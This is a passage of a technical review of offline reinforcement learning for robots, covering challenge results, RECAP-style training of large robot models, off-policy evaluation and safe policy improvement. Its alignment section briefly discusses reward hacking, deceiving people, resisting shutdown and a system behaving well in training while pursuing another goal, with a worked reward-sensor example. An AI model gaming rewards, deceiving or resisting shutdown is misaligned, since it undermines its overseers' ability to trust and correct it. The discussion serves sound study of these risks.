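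The winning team, Qiang Wang and Robert McCarthy of University College Dublin, used cloning. Their main problem was finding the expert attempts in the half-weak logs, because expert and weak attempts often earned similar scores. They trained a network to recognise the style of behaviour in a small set of the highest-scoring attempts, then used it to find similar attempts in the rest of the log. They added these to the set, retrained the network, and repeated the process until the set stopped growing. They also rotated the recordings to make extra training data, since the three fingers are arranged symmetrically. Because real fingers are not identical, the team adjusted the training to fit the original recordings better.

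The runners-up used TD3+BC with an added penalty for taking very different actions in similar states, which makes the policy less sensitive to noise. Two teams shared third place. One used supervised learning and ignored camera readings that arrived too late or were too uncertain. The other used IQL with extra generated data and gave the policy a short history of observations and actions as input.

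The table gives success rates in percent. The last row is CRR from the benchmark above.

| Method | Push, expert | Push, half weak | Lift, expert | Lift, half weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policies that produced the log | 92 | 51 | 66 | 40 |
| first: filtered cloning | 82 | 83 | 48 | 46 |
| second: TD3+BC with smoothing | 80 | 71 | 28 | 13 |
| third: cloning with camera checks | 80 | 69 | 40 | 11 |
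| third: IQL with history | 79 | 59 | 25 | 3 |
| benchmark: CRR | 87 | 84 | 54 | 29 |

The organisers concluded that cloning with suitable filtering can work better on real robots than more elaborate offline methods. The official scores support this, since the winner's average return was about 785 and CRR's was 714. The success rates support it less clearly, because CRR beat the winner on three of the four logs and averaged 64 percent to the winner's 65. However, CRR had the benefit of settings tuned in a simulator.

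The winning filter also suited these logs, in which one consistent expert made half the attempts. Logs from a single operator who was mediocre throughout would have contained no expert attempts to select.

### A robot arm and a glass lid

In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) argued that logs with deliberately bad attempts are unrealistic for robots. Random or half-trained behaviour can damage the hardware, so a laboratory is more likely to have safe, mostly successful recordings of several related tasks.

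The researchers wrote a controller by hand for each of four table-top tasks and used them to record about 3,000 attempts with a standard robot arm. One task was to reach a position. In the others, the arm had to slide a heavy glass lid across the table, lift it 10 centimetres, or pick it up and place it on a chopping board. Testing the trained policies took more than 3,500 further attempts. In total, the study took over 6,500 attempts, 800 robot hours and 270 hours of human labour.

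The group compared cloning with AWAC, IQL and MOReL, which learns a dynamics model. Each policy had 12 test runs, and a run's score was the highest reward it reached at any point. The table gives the best average score when each policy trained only on recordings of its own task.

| Task | Best cloning policy | Best offline reinforcement learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| reach | 0.924 | 0.925 (AWAC) |
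| slide | 0.681 | 0.767 (IQL) |
| lift | 0.823 | 0.880 (IQL) |
| pick and place | 0.818 | 0.750 (MOReL) |

IQL outperformed cloning at sliding and lifting by a statistically significant margin, even though the recordings were mostly successful, which should have favored cloning. Cloning did better at pick and place, the hardest task.

These are each method's best results across four ways of representing the robot's state and actions, and the choice mattered a lot. A policy can output either a target position for each joint or a change from the current position. Cloning usually did best with target positions, while the offline methods did best with changes. With target positions, none of the cloned policies crashed the arm violently during testing, but six of the offline policies did, all of them trained on recordings of a careful controller. One likely reason is that the arm can lunge towards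 a wrong target position that is far away, whereas limiting the policy to small changes also limits each mistake.

Zhou and colleagues also tested narrow coverage by removing every slide that began in the middle of the table. This lowered the cloned policy's score from a middle start from 0.791 to 0.764, while none of the three offline methods got worse. But the drop for cloning is small, and the test only required the policies to handle starts between two areas that the remaining data still covered.

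In a harder test, the goal moved, whereas in the training recordings it had always stayed still. The arm had to slide the lid along the outline of a circle, a square or a digit. The cloned policy got stuck on the circle, the square and the digit 8, while the offline methods traced most of the shapes. This is stronger evidence for offline reinforcement learning than the middle-of-the-table test, though the paper compares the traced curves only by eye.

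### When more recordings helped

The four tasks share movements, so recordings of one might help with another. Zhou and colleagues pooled the data, recalculated the rewards for the target task and retrained every method. The table shows scores for lifting the lid.

| Training data | Cloning | MOReL | AWAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lift only | 0.823 | 0.678 | 0.863 | 0.880 |
| slide and lift | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.899 | 0.863 |
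| slide, lift, and pick and place | 0.609 | 0.896 | 0.728 | 0.684 |

Cloning, which copies every recording regardless of the goal, got worse as soon as the data included other tasks. MOReL improved with each added task. Its model only has to predict how the arm and lid move, and recordings of any task are useful for that. AWAC and IQL both did worse with all three tasks than with two. In their simulated study, Cetin and co-authors found a similar drop in performance and removed most of it with larger networks, but Zhou's group did not test this.

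On the pick-and-place task, IQL scored higher after training only on sliding (0.810) than after training on pick-and-place recordings (0.601), because the policy trained on sliding was better at grasping the lid. That policy also earned extra reward for getting the lid closer to the board, so its higher score does not necessarily mean that it placed the lid successfully more often.

### Large models that learn from their own attempts

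Newer robot policies are much larger and handle many tasks. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs a short sequence of movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text, then train it to copy human demonstrations. According to Physical Intelligence, a company that builds such models, this training is enough to make a robot succeed about half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

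The company addresses this with RECAP, a method introduced in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts, including failures, and with corrections from people who take control when the robot is about to fail.

RECAP first trains a value function to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt receives a large extra penalty. The value function learns from the recorded outcome of each attempt, without bootstrapping from its own estimates, so overestimates cannot compound. However, it estimates the value of the average behaviour in the data, not of the best way to continue.

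RECAP then computes an *advantage* for each action, which measures how much better or worse off the robot is than expected. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 40 steps left. After 10 more steps, it should have 30 left. If it has only 20 left, the advantage is 10. If it drops a sleeve and has 45 left, the advantage is -15. RECAP labels actions "positive" if their advantage is above a chosen threshold and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all of them by supervised learning, with the label as part of its input, and after deployment it always receives the label "positive". This resembles a Decision Transformer, except that the label is based on how each action compares with what was expected in that situation.

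The first stage of training is fully offline and uses tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots. The developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of one task. After the robot attempts the task, they add the recordings to the log and train again from the original model. They may repeat this cycle. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they ran two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots. For assembling boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections.

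Nearly all of this data is offline. If every box attempt had lasted the full 600 seconds allowed for success, the 1,920 attempts would add up to 320 hours, about 3 percent of even 10,000 hours of demonstrations. Yet on espresso making and a varied laundry task, the practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after offline training and fine-tuning on demonstrations.

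Human corrections cannot account for all of that. The T-shirt robot received none during its two rounds, and its successes per hour still rose by about 50 percent. In a stricter test, the collar had to face up, and the starting position was one where the earlier policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 unaided attempts raised the success rate to 97 percent. Box assembly, however, slowed down after the first round of practice and sped up only after the second.

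Amin and colleagues call their procedure "iterated 'offline' updates" because the model does not change while the robot collects data. Lange and co-authors, in their 2012 survey, call this kind of procedure growing batch learning. Unlike pure offline learning, it still requires the robot to act with an unfinished policy.

### When the corrections are poor

RECAP labels every human correction as a positive action. *ROVE* (2026), a June study from XPENG Robotics, examines what happens when some corrections are poor. An operator uses motion capture to control the whole body of a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, while watching through a headset. The operator cannot feel what the robot touches and has to take over when a movement is already going wrong. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull a hand back before they start to help.

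The two tasks were wiping writing off a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. A policy trained by simply cloning the corrections made the robot hesitate and did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

ROVE splits each correction into an adjustment period and a recovery period. It places the penalty for failure at the point where the operator begins to make real progress, so the states before that point get low values and the recovery does not. With everything else unchanged, moving the penalty back to the moment of takeover lowered the success rate on the whiteboard from 65 to 50 percent, or from 13 to 10 successes in 20 test runs per policy.

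ROVE's value function uses an expectile, as IQL does, to estimate what the better attempts achieved. But ROVE applies the expectile directly to outcomes, which loses IQL's protection against lucky actions. It does this because it also learns values from videos of people doing the tasks, which contain no robot actions from which to compute a Q-value.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard (seven more successes in 20 test runs) and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent with the toaster (nine more in 30).

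Practice made up a much larger share of the task data than in RECAP. The whiteboard policy started with 225 demonstrations and gained 232 episodes over the three rounds, while the toaster policy started with 220 and gained 270, so slightly more than half of the robot episodes for each task came from practice. Both policies started from a model that had already trained offline on other data. *ROVE* describes the method as mainly offline or iterative offline, since each update uses a fixed log.

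### Practice that is already in the log

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) presents the successor to the RECAP model. The new model is trained on demonstrations, failed attempts and runs by earlier models, some of which had improved through reinforcement learning. Without labels, the policy would average the good and bad behaviour in this data, so the developers label each recording with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and mark the segments that contain mistakes. At run time, they instruct the robot to work fast, at high quality and without mistakes.

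The new model makes espresso about as well as versions that had specialised through RECAP, without any extra training on that task. It was trained by supervised learning on a fixed log, so its training is offline by the usual definition. But the log contains the results of earlier models' practice, so the result does not show that demonstrations alone would have been enough. The training also relies on quality scores and mistake labels that people added to the log.

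Since October 2026, other developers have been able to use the company's models in a similar way. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a trial service in which customers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune a model on them and run it. Each fine-tuning run is offline, though a customer can record a robot using the new policy and upload the recordings for another round.

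### Learning across a fleet

Other groups update the policy while the robots are working. *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with an offline stage, then continues training on 16 two-armed robots that share one policy. The robots send their attempts and occasional human corrections to a central learner, and regularly receive an updated policy. Training mixes the new data with the original log.

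The value function is trained with a variant of IQL that learns a distribution of values for each state and computes its targets from a quantile of that distribution. This can preserve a rare success that IQL would undervalue. If 10 percent of logged grips are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the 95th percentile is 1, while IQL's expectile at τ = 0.9 is only 0.5. But if only 1 percent are worth 1, the 95th percentile is 0, and the good grips have no effect on the estimate.

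One policy averaged 95 percent success on eight tasks, ranging from restocking groceries to making tea and cocktails. The largest gains came on the tasks that take three to five minutes. The online stage typically needed only a few hours, although four hours on 16 robots would produce 64 hours of experience. Wang and colleagues say that "offline data alone is insufficient" for reliable deployment, and they criticise RECAP's separate rounds as too slow when conditions change.

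*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the approach to up to 96 robots and uses no additional expert demonstrations or corrections during deployment. It measures the benefit of a larger fleet while keeping the collection time per robot fixed, so doubling the fleet also doubles the data. This comparison alone therefore cannot show whether the policy benefits from the robots' varied experience or only from having more data.

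## Judging a policy before it runs

The teams in the Real Robot Challenge could choose between policies by running them on the robots. An engineer with only a log has to choose without running them, usually from many policies. Every offline method has *hyperparameters*, settings fixed before training, such as CQL's α, IQL's τ or the size of the networks, and each combination produces a different policy. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies for each of their simulated tasks and found that the results depended heavily on these settings. Engineers can rarely try them all on hardware, and Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, call such comparisons costly and often infeasible.

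### Two scores that mislead

In supervised learning, an engineer sets some data aside and keeps the network with the lowest error on it. The equivalent in offline reinforcement learning is the critic's average squared error against its targets on held-out log entries. A critic that overestimates values can still have a very low error, because its targets contain the same overestimates.

The score can also rank the wrong critic higher when outcomes are partly random. Suppose lowering the gripper leaves the glass centred half the time and off-centre the other half. A centred glass always holds, for a reward of 1, and an off-centre one always slips, for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, lowering the gripper is worth 0.45.

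| | True Q-values | Wrong Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| lowering the gripper | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| gripping a centred glass | 1 | 0.8 |
| gripping an off-centre glass | 0 | 0.2 |
| average squared error on the log | 0.101 | 0.056 |

With the true values, the target for lowering is either 0.9 or 0, so the estimate misses by 0.45 every time. With the wrong values, the target is either 0.72 or 0.18, so the estimate misses by only 0.27. That reduction more than offsets the errors of 0.2 on the grips, so the wrong critic scores better, and a larger log doesn't change that.

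van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain that the squared error contains the variance of the target, which differs from one critic to the next. Removing it generally takes two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, and a robot's log rarely has those.

A policy can also be scored by the critic's prediction of its return. Choosing the policy with the highest prediction repeats, across whole policies, the maximisation that inflated the critic's values. Paine's group observed this problem with D4PG, an actor-critic method that has no policy constraint. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG's critics predicted the highest returns of the three methods tested, but its policies performed the worst.

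CQL's value predictions are pessimistic, but comparing them is still an unsafe way to choose α, the weight on the pessimism penalty. A larger α lowers the predictions, so an engineer who picks the highest prediction will tend to pick the smallest α, which gives the least protection against overestimation.

### Reweighting the log

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. The oldest approach, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to logged trajectories that the new policy would have been likely to produce. It needs whole trajectories with their rewards, and the probability of each logged action under both the old policy and the new one. The weight of a trajectory is the product, over all its steps, of

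(probability under the new policy) / (probability under the behaviour policy)

The estimate is the average of the weighted returns. It is correct in expectation if the behaviour probabilities are right and the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action the new policy might take. It does not rely on a network to extrapolate, but its variance is high.

Suppose the new policy is deterministic and always chooses an action that the logging policy took half the time. A logged trajectory counts only if it matches the new policy at every step, and each matching step doubles its weight. Over 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million matches (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and its weight is about a million. A log of 10,000 trajectories has a 99 percent chance of containing no match, which makes the estimate 0. If it contains one match with a return of 1, the estimate is about 105, even though the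 maximum possible return is 1.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns, but if only one trajectory matches the policy, it alone determines the estimate. Another refinement weights each reward using only the steps up to it, which doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end. *Doubly robust* estimators start from a Q-function and use the weights only to correct it, though the corrections can still be very noisy.

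A newer family of methods estimates how often the new policy would visit each state-action pair, relative to how often that pair appears in the log. Each log entry then needs one ratio instead of a product of twenty ratios. However, the ratio is itself an estimate, and it is infinite if the new policy would make a hard squeeze that isn't in the log.

Data from human operators poses a more basic difficulty because it doesn't include the probabilities of their actions. Evaluators have to estimate these from the log before they can compute any weights that use them.

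### Fitted Q-evaluation and simulated runs

*Fitted Q-evaluation* needs only the ordinary four-item log entries and the policy. It trains a new critic while keeping the policy π fixed, with the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

and its output is the average Q-value of the policy's actions in the starting states. There is no maximum in the target, and the policy can't move towards whatever the new critic overrates.

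Fitted Q-evaluation works well for a policy that takes only actions found in the log. If the policy grips gently, the target for lowering the gripper uses the gentle grip's value, so it is correct even if the network overestimates the value of squeezing hard. But if the policy squeezes hard, the overestimated value enters the target, just as it does in training. Fitted Q-evaluation would then rank the policy that breaks the glass above the one that holds it.

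Fitted Q-evaluation also has hyperparameters, and Miyaguchi (2022) says in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* that this undermines its usefulness in real applications. To choose them, the engineer has to compare critics on held-out data, and the critic with the lowest squared error may not be the best one.

Van der Laan's group avoids this problem with a tournament. For each pair of critics, it multiplies one critic's held-out errors by the difference between the two critics' Q-values and averages the products. Because the errors are not squared, random misses in opposite directions cancel. In the table above, the true critic scores 0 against the wrong one, while the wrong critic scores 0.02 against the true one. The full method subtracts a penalty for large differences and keeps the critic whose worst score is lowest. On hopper data, it was often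 more accurate than an earlier tournament. But the group assumes that the log covers everything the policy would do, so the tournament may not expose the hard squeeze.

*Model-based evaluation* trains a dynamics model on the log, runs the policy in it many times and averages the predicted returns. It needs no behaviour probabilities, and an engineer can inspect the simulated attempts. But the model has the same flaws as when it is used for training. Its errors build up over a long run, and it may wrongly predict that a hard squeeze holds the glass. If the policy was trained in the same model, it has probably already learned to exploit such errors, and the evaluation will reward it for doing so again.

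Published results for model-based methods may also overstate how well they work. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that earlier methods took the rule for when an attempt ends, such as when the robot falls, directly from the simulator, even though a log does not include that rule.

### How well the estimates rank policies

Estimated returns can be far from the real ones and still rank policies correctly. Researchers therefore often report the rank correlation between estimated and real returns, along with *regret at k*, the gap in real return between the best policy overall and the best of the k policies with the highest estimates. If the best policy returns 0.9 and the best of the top three returns 0.8, the regret at 3 is 0.1.

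On these measures, Paine's group could reliably choose a policy close to the best one available when they used a suitable offline method and evaluator. Retraining a critic with fitted Q-evaluation greatly reduced overestimation on every task, and the retrained critic's average value in the starting states was a better guide than the alternatives they tried. One alternative, adapted from Irpan's group, subtracts the average Q-value of all logged actions from the average for actions in successful attempts.

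The accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation depends on the offline method that trained the policy. Three quarters of the 256 policies came from behavior cloning or a weighted form of it, and these were easier to evaluate because they stayed close to the logged data. The estimates for the D4PG policies, which most need checking, remained the least accurate even after retraining.

A more recent test by Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, is much less encouraging. They trained 16 policies on each of 16 simulated walking datasets, using four methods with four settings each. They then compared the policy ranked first by fitted Q-evaluation with the one that did best in test runs. On their scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best that fine-tuning within the budget could have achieved in hindsight.

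| Robot | Best of the 16 | Chosen by fitted Q-evaluation | Chosen by test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper | 59.1 | 17.6 | 58.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 91.3 | 52.9 | 91.0 |
| Walker2d | 83.4 | 23.8 | 82.1 |
| ant | 82.1 | 29.9 | 81.8 |
| average | 79.0 | 31.0 | 78.5 |

The off-policy choice lost well over half of the available score on average. The table doesn't include a randomly picked policy, so we can't tell from it whether the estimates were better than chance, although the group says they often correlated with the real returns. The two studies used different tasks, candidate policies and evaluator settings, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much. An engineer with a new robot would not know which result to expect.

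Even in a perfect ranking of sixteen policies, the top one may be terrible. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that deployment may require an absolute estimate of a policy's quality to judge its cost and danger.

### Tuning with hidden test runs

Most published results avoid the selection problem by choosing hyperparameters with online tests, which the offline setting does not allow. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers report results for the best hyperparameters without addressing how to find them. Researchers train the policies on the log alone, but then run them in the simulator and report the best score. This affects many of the benchmark scores in earlier sections, including those for RIQL, whose settings Yang's group tuned separately for each kind of corruption.

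Reporting only the best setting favours erratic methods. Suppose one method produces ten policies, of which one scores 100 and nine score 20, while another method's policies all score 50. A paper that reports the best setting would give 100 for the first method and 50 for the second. But an engineer who can run only one policy, picked at random, would score 28 on average with the first method. The engineer would have to run four different policies from that method before the expected best score, 52, exceeded the second method's 50.

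In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) made this calculation using published returns for the hopper. They computed the expected best return if an engineer could run only a given number of randomly chosen policies. A dash means that the method had fewer settings than that number.

| Policies run | Cloning | CQL | BCQ | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1794 | 1773 | 1325 | 11 |
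| 2 | 2057 | 1954 | 1605 | 18 |
| 3 | 2179 | 2072 | 1742 | 24 |
| 8 | – | 2391 | 1986 | 46 |
| 30 | – | 2832 | – | 78 |

The usual comparison, between the best of CQL's 30 settings and the best of cloning's three, puts CQL 30 percent ahead. When at most four runs are possible, cloning has the higher return. Its lead is only about 1 percent for a single run and 5 percent for two or three, so the fairer conclusion is that CQL's advantage disappears. Similar reversals occurred on other simulated robots, and cloning was also competitive in energy management, finance and industrial control when few runs were possible.

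None of the tested methods for choosing which policies to run was best everywhere, and picking at random sometimes matched or beat fitted Q-evaluation. Choosing the policy whose actions were closest to those in the log often did reasonably well, perhaps because it acts as an additional policy constraint.

These calculations assume that running a policy reveals its true average return, but each run gives only one noisy result. Jackson's group therefore measured the budget in individual episodes and simulated an engineer who divides them among eight policies, returning to those that look promising or have had few trials. They tested ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, was best at some budget on five datasets, and IQL on four. Outside the walking tasks, the three model-based methods never ranked above sixth and did not beat cloning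 at any budget.

More testing sometimes made the choice worse. Among ReBRAC's policies for the hopper, Jackson and colleagues found a cluster of "distractor policies", which had a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always scores 60, and seven others score 100 a third of the time and 20 otherwise, for an average of 47. If the engineer runs each policy once and picks the highest score, there is a 94 percent chance of picking one of the seven worse policies. Running each policy several times reduces this risk but uses more of the testing budget.

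### Spending a limited budget

Test runs can also serve as training data, so an engineer has to divide the budget between finding a good policy and improving one. In the study of 16 walking datasets, Bozkurt's group alternated between the two. Their method fine-tunes one candidate for 10,000 steps, tests it for another 10,000, and forecasts how good it could become with the remaining budget. It then continues with whichever candidate has the highest optimistic forecast. It uses fitted Q-evaluation only to order the candidates it has not yet tried.

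With 160,000 steps, this approach scored 85.0 on average, against 78.5 for using every step for tests. More than half of that gain came from one dataset, the hopper's random log, where all 16 policies started out poor. Using every step to fine-tune the policy that fitted Q-evaluation ranked highest scored only 36.7. On one walker dataset, fine-tuning that policy lowered its score from 22.7 to 6.1.

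At the TriFinger's rate of 50 commands a second, 160,000 steps would take about 53 minutes, plus the time to reset the robot. That time is worth spending to avoid choosing a policy that scores 31 over one that scores 79, provided the bad candidates don't break the robot.

The follow-up, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), extended the tests to mazes, simple arms and other control tasks, and stopped using off-policy estimates because their accuracy can be limited. With a million steps of fine-tuning, the adaptive method scored 82.3, compared with 64.3 for fine-tuning one random candidate and 63.1 for splitting the steps equally among candidates. The best policy without any fine-tuning scored 28.6. A million steps is a lot of practice, as many as most of the logs contained.

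Both studies took place in simulators and measured their budgets in steps, without counting falls. A run that broke a robot's arm would therefore use no more of the budget than any other run of the same length. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, which considers the best policy found but not the risks of running the others.

### A promise not to do much worse

*Safe policy improvement* asks for a guarantee before the new policy runs at all. If J(π) is the average return of the new policy and J(β) that of the behaviour policy, the guarantee is

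J(π) ≥ J(β) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ

For example, if the operators average 0.7 and ζ and δ are both 0.05, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the new policy averages at least 0.65. The probability reflects chance variation in which data were logged.

*High-confidence policy improvement*, which Thomas and co-authors developed in 2015, estimates the new policy's return by importance sampling and calculates a lower confidence limit on that return. If the limit is too low, the old policy is kept. For the test to be valid, it has to use data that was not used to choose the new policy.

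Judging a policy this way can require a lot of data. For the deterministic policy described earlier, no weight exceeds 8 on a task of only three steps. Even then, Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound on the error of an average, requires about 38,000 trajectories for a margin of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. For 20 steps, it requires about 660 trillion. Thomas and co-authors used sharper bounds, but long tasks remain difficult unless the new policy stays very close to the old one.

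*SPIBB*, from Laroche and co-authors, counts how often the log records each action in each state. If the count is below a set threshold, the new policy must take that action in that state exactly as often as the behaviour policy did. It is free to optimise the rest. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the log has 900 gentle grips, 95 firm grips and 5 hard squeezes in the same state. The new policy may switch entirely from gentle to firm grips, but it must still squeeze hard 0.5 percent of the time, even if all five squeezes broke the glass. A variant lets the new policy squeeze hard less often, but not more. Counting is awkward for a robot with continuous sensor readings, because the robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice.

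CQL has a guarantee of the same form. In Theorem 3.6 of the 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues prove it with

ζ = 2 × [C₁/(1 − γ) + γRC₂/(1 − γ)²] × E[√(|A|/n(s)) × √(D(s) + 1)] − G

R is the largest reward, |A| is the number of possible actions, and n(s) is the number of log entries in state s. C₁ and C₂ depend on the required confidence, and E averages over the states the new policy would visit. D(s) is the divergence that CQL penalises.

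The first term accounts for the risk that the log is unrepresentative by chance. G is the new policy's gain over the old one in a model built only from the log's frequencies. If G is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees an actual improvement.

For a policy that always takes the same action in a state, the two square roots combine into √(|A|/m), where m is the number of times the log records that action in that state. More records of the chosen action therefore reduce the risk, but the formula's numerical values are much less useful. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and C₂ = 1, the second part of the bracket alone makes the factor in front 19,800. With ten possible actions and 1,000 records of the chosen one in every state, the first term is at least 1,980, although no policy can earn more than 100. Reducing this term to 100 would take about 392,000 records of the chosen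 action per state. For continuous movements, |A| is infinite and the formula gives no limit. The theorem also assumes a policy that exactly maximises CQL's penalised objective, which a trained network may not do.

### Better on average, with more broken glass

All three guarantees concern the average return, and a policy can raise the average while causing accidents that never happened before. Suppose the operators hold the glass in 70 percent of attempts and let it slip unharmed in the rest. Their average return, without discounting, is 0.7. A new policy holds the glass in 98 percent of attempts and shatters it in the other 2 percent. With a reward of −10 for a broken glass, its average is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. The new policy passes the safety test even with ζ = 0, although the operators never broke a glass.

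A harsher penalty would change the verdict only if the designer set it below −14. If the designer had not thought of breakage and left its reward at 0, the new policy would average 0.98 and look even better. A separate limit on the harm from accidents avoids some of this problem but provides a different guarantee.

Test runs can also easily miss rare accidents. A policy that breaks 2 percent of glasses has an 82 percent chance of breaking none in ten runs. Even if 300 runs pass without a breakage, we can rule out only breakage rates above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

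## The argument that offline training is safer for robots

A robot that learns to grip by trial and error may break many glasses before it learns to be gentle. An engineer who trains a policy on last month's recordings breaks none. This is the usual safety argument for offline training, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Learning by trial and error requires actions whose results nobody knows yet.
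2. On a physical robot, some of these actions can injure people or break equipment.
3. Offline training makes the robot take no actions at all.
4. So training itself cannot cause this kind of harm.

In their 2020 tutorial, Levine and colleagues make the safety argument most strongly for medicine and driving. They write that clinicians would find it difficult to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and they rule out using a partly trained one. A car that explores could endanger its passengers. For robotics, they cite expense rather than danger as the obstacle to online learning in their introduction. Zhou and colleagues apply the safety argument to robots directly, as a reason to learn from existing logs. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also note that offline training executes no potentially unsafe actions.

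The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to training. A robot can still cause harm while someone records the training data, while engineers test the trained policies, and while it does its job. In Zhou's study, over half of the robot arm's attempts were tests of newly trained policies.

The second premise matters more for some robots than for others. A light arm behind a fence can do little damage by exploring, but a heavy one working among people could kill someone.

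### A broader case for imitating people

A broader version of the argument has also existed since 2022 in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It concerns policies, such as the Decision Transformer, that imitate human recordings and aim for a high return. It includes the same point about exploration and adds that the policy is already fairly competent when it first acts. Both points apply to offline methods in general, although a badly trained policy may not be competent.

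Human recordings can reflect values that the designer left out of the reward, though this matters mainly for imitation. Suppose a vase stands between a robot's gripper and the glass it has to pick up, and the reward depends only on the grip. If the operators always reached around the vase, a policy that imitates them will probably do so too.

Q-learning gives the robot no such reason to avoid the vase. Suppose the route around it takes five actions, the route through it takes three, and the last action of either earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the route around is worth 0.66 and the route through is worth 0.81. A policy constraint or a pessimistic critic would discourage the route through the vase as long as it is missing from the log. But if a few operators knocked the vase over, their recordings would look best because they were the shortest.

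Imitation should also produce fewer novel behaviours of any kind, including *reward hacking* (earning a high reward without doing the task), deceiving people and resisting being switched off. But a policy limited to what people do can't do much better than the best of them.

This protection depends on how hard the user pushes for reward. Suppose the gripper bumped the reward sensor in one recording out of 10,000, producing a reward of 10, while every other recording had a reward of 1. The table shows how often the policy would repeat the bump under three ways of asking for a good result.

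| What the user asks for | Share of attempts with the bump |
|---|---|
| a return of exactly 1 | 0% |
| a return in the top 5 percent of the recordings | 0.2% |
| each trajectory's original probability multiplied by e^return, then rescaled | 45% |

Asking for the top 5 percent can make a behaviour at most 20 times as common as in the log. The last rule, which gives the policy that maximises the average return minus the KL divergence from pure imitation, has no such limit. Even with this penalty for leaving human behaviour, the policy can do a great deal of reward hacking when the false reward is large.

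People who argue that imitation is safer accept serious caveats. A network trained to imitate may behave in unfamiliar ways in unfamiliar situations. It may reproduce human actions through a very unhuman internal process, which makes its behaviour hard to predict when conditions change. Harmful behaviour may also differ only slightly from good behaviour, so staying close to the recordings may not exclude it. Imitation also does not rule out a system that behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. The original argument was a sketch that proposed experiments but reported no results.

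### Someone has to record the data

Training adds no risk if the log is a by-product of work that people would have done anyway, which is why Zhou's proposal to reuse recordings from the safe operation of related tasks is appealing. Zhou's group argues that collecting random movements on a real robot would require comprehensive safety constraints and expert supervision, and that the experts could spend the same hours recording useful data.

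A log of safe behaviour, however, contains little information about what is dangerous. Many methods for learning safe policies offline estimate the limits of safe behaviour from recorded violations, and they need many of them. *Bresa* (2025) uses 50,000 recorded steps to train a policy for a maze with frequent contact, and 6,034 of those steps (about one in eight) violate a constraint. Collecting such a log on fragile hardware would defeat the purpose of offline training.

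Failures in the training data also need to be labelled. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) includes collisions in its data but separates them from successful journeys, because a learner that treats both alike may become too cautious or pick up unsafe behaviour.

Supervising data collection can protect people and equipment, but it can also leave evidence of danger out of the training data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot recordings in which someone stops the robot just before a collision. The last recorded state is safe only because that person intervened.

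Suppose a wheeled robot approaches a wall at 1 metre per second. Its own brakes need 25 centimetres to stop it, while the supervisor's emergency brake needs 5. If the supervisor acts when the robot is 10 centimetres from the wall, the log contains no collision. A policy that reaches the same state without a supervisor will hit the wall whatever it does. Methods that treat every logged state as safe will miss this danger, and Xue and colleagues report that this mistake leads to failures after deployment.

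Their remedy, PROCO, assigns each state a number h(s) that is positive if the state is unsafe, and estimates

V(s) = min over policies of [max over future steps of h]

If V(s) is positive, even the best policy cannot avoid a violation. To estimate V without recorded accidents, PROCO uses a language model to turn a written description of the danger into a rule for recognising unsafe states. It then simulates accidents in a dynamics model trained on the log. In simulated tasks, adding PROCO to existing methods improved their safety performance by over 400 percent on logs without violations. But someone still has to describe the danger, so the rule will omit any hazard that nobody thought of, just as a reward function would.

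### The first deployment is also a trial

A policy that differs from the operators' behaviour takes untested actions when it first runs, so the first two premises apply to deployment as well. Even a careful log does not prevent this, as the violent crashes in Zhou's study showed. Wachi and colleagues say that policies from offline safety methods are often either unsafe or too cautious.

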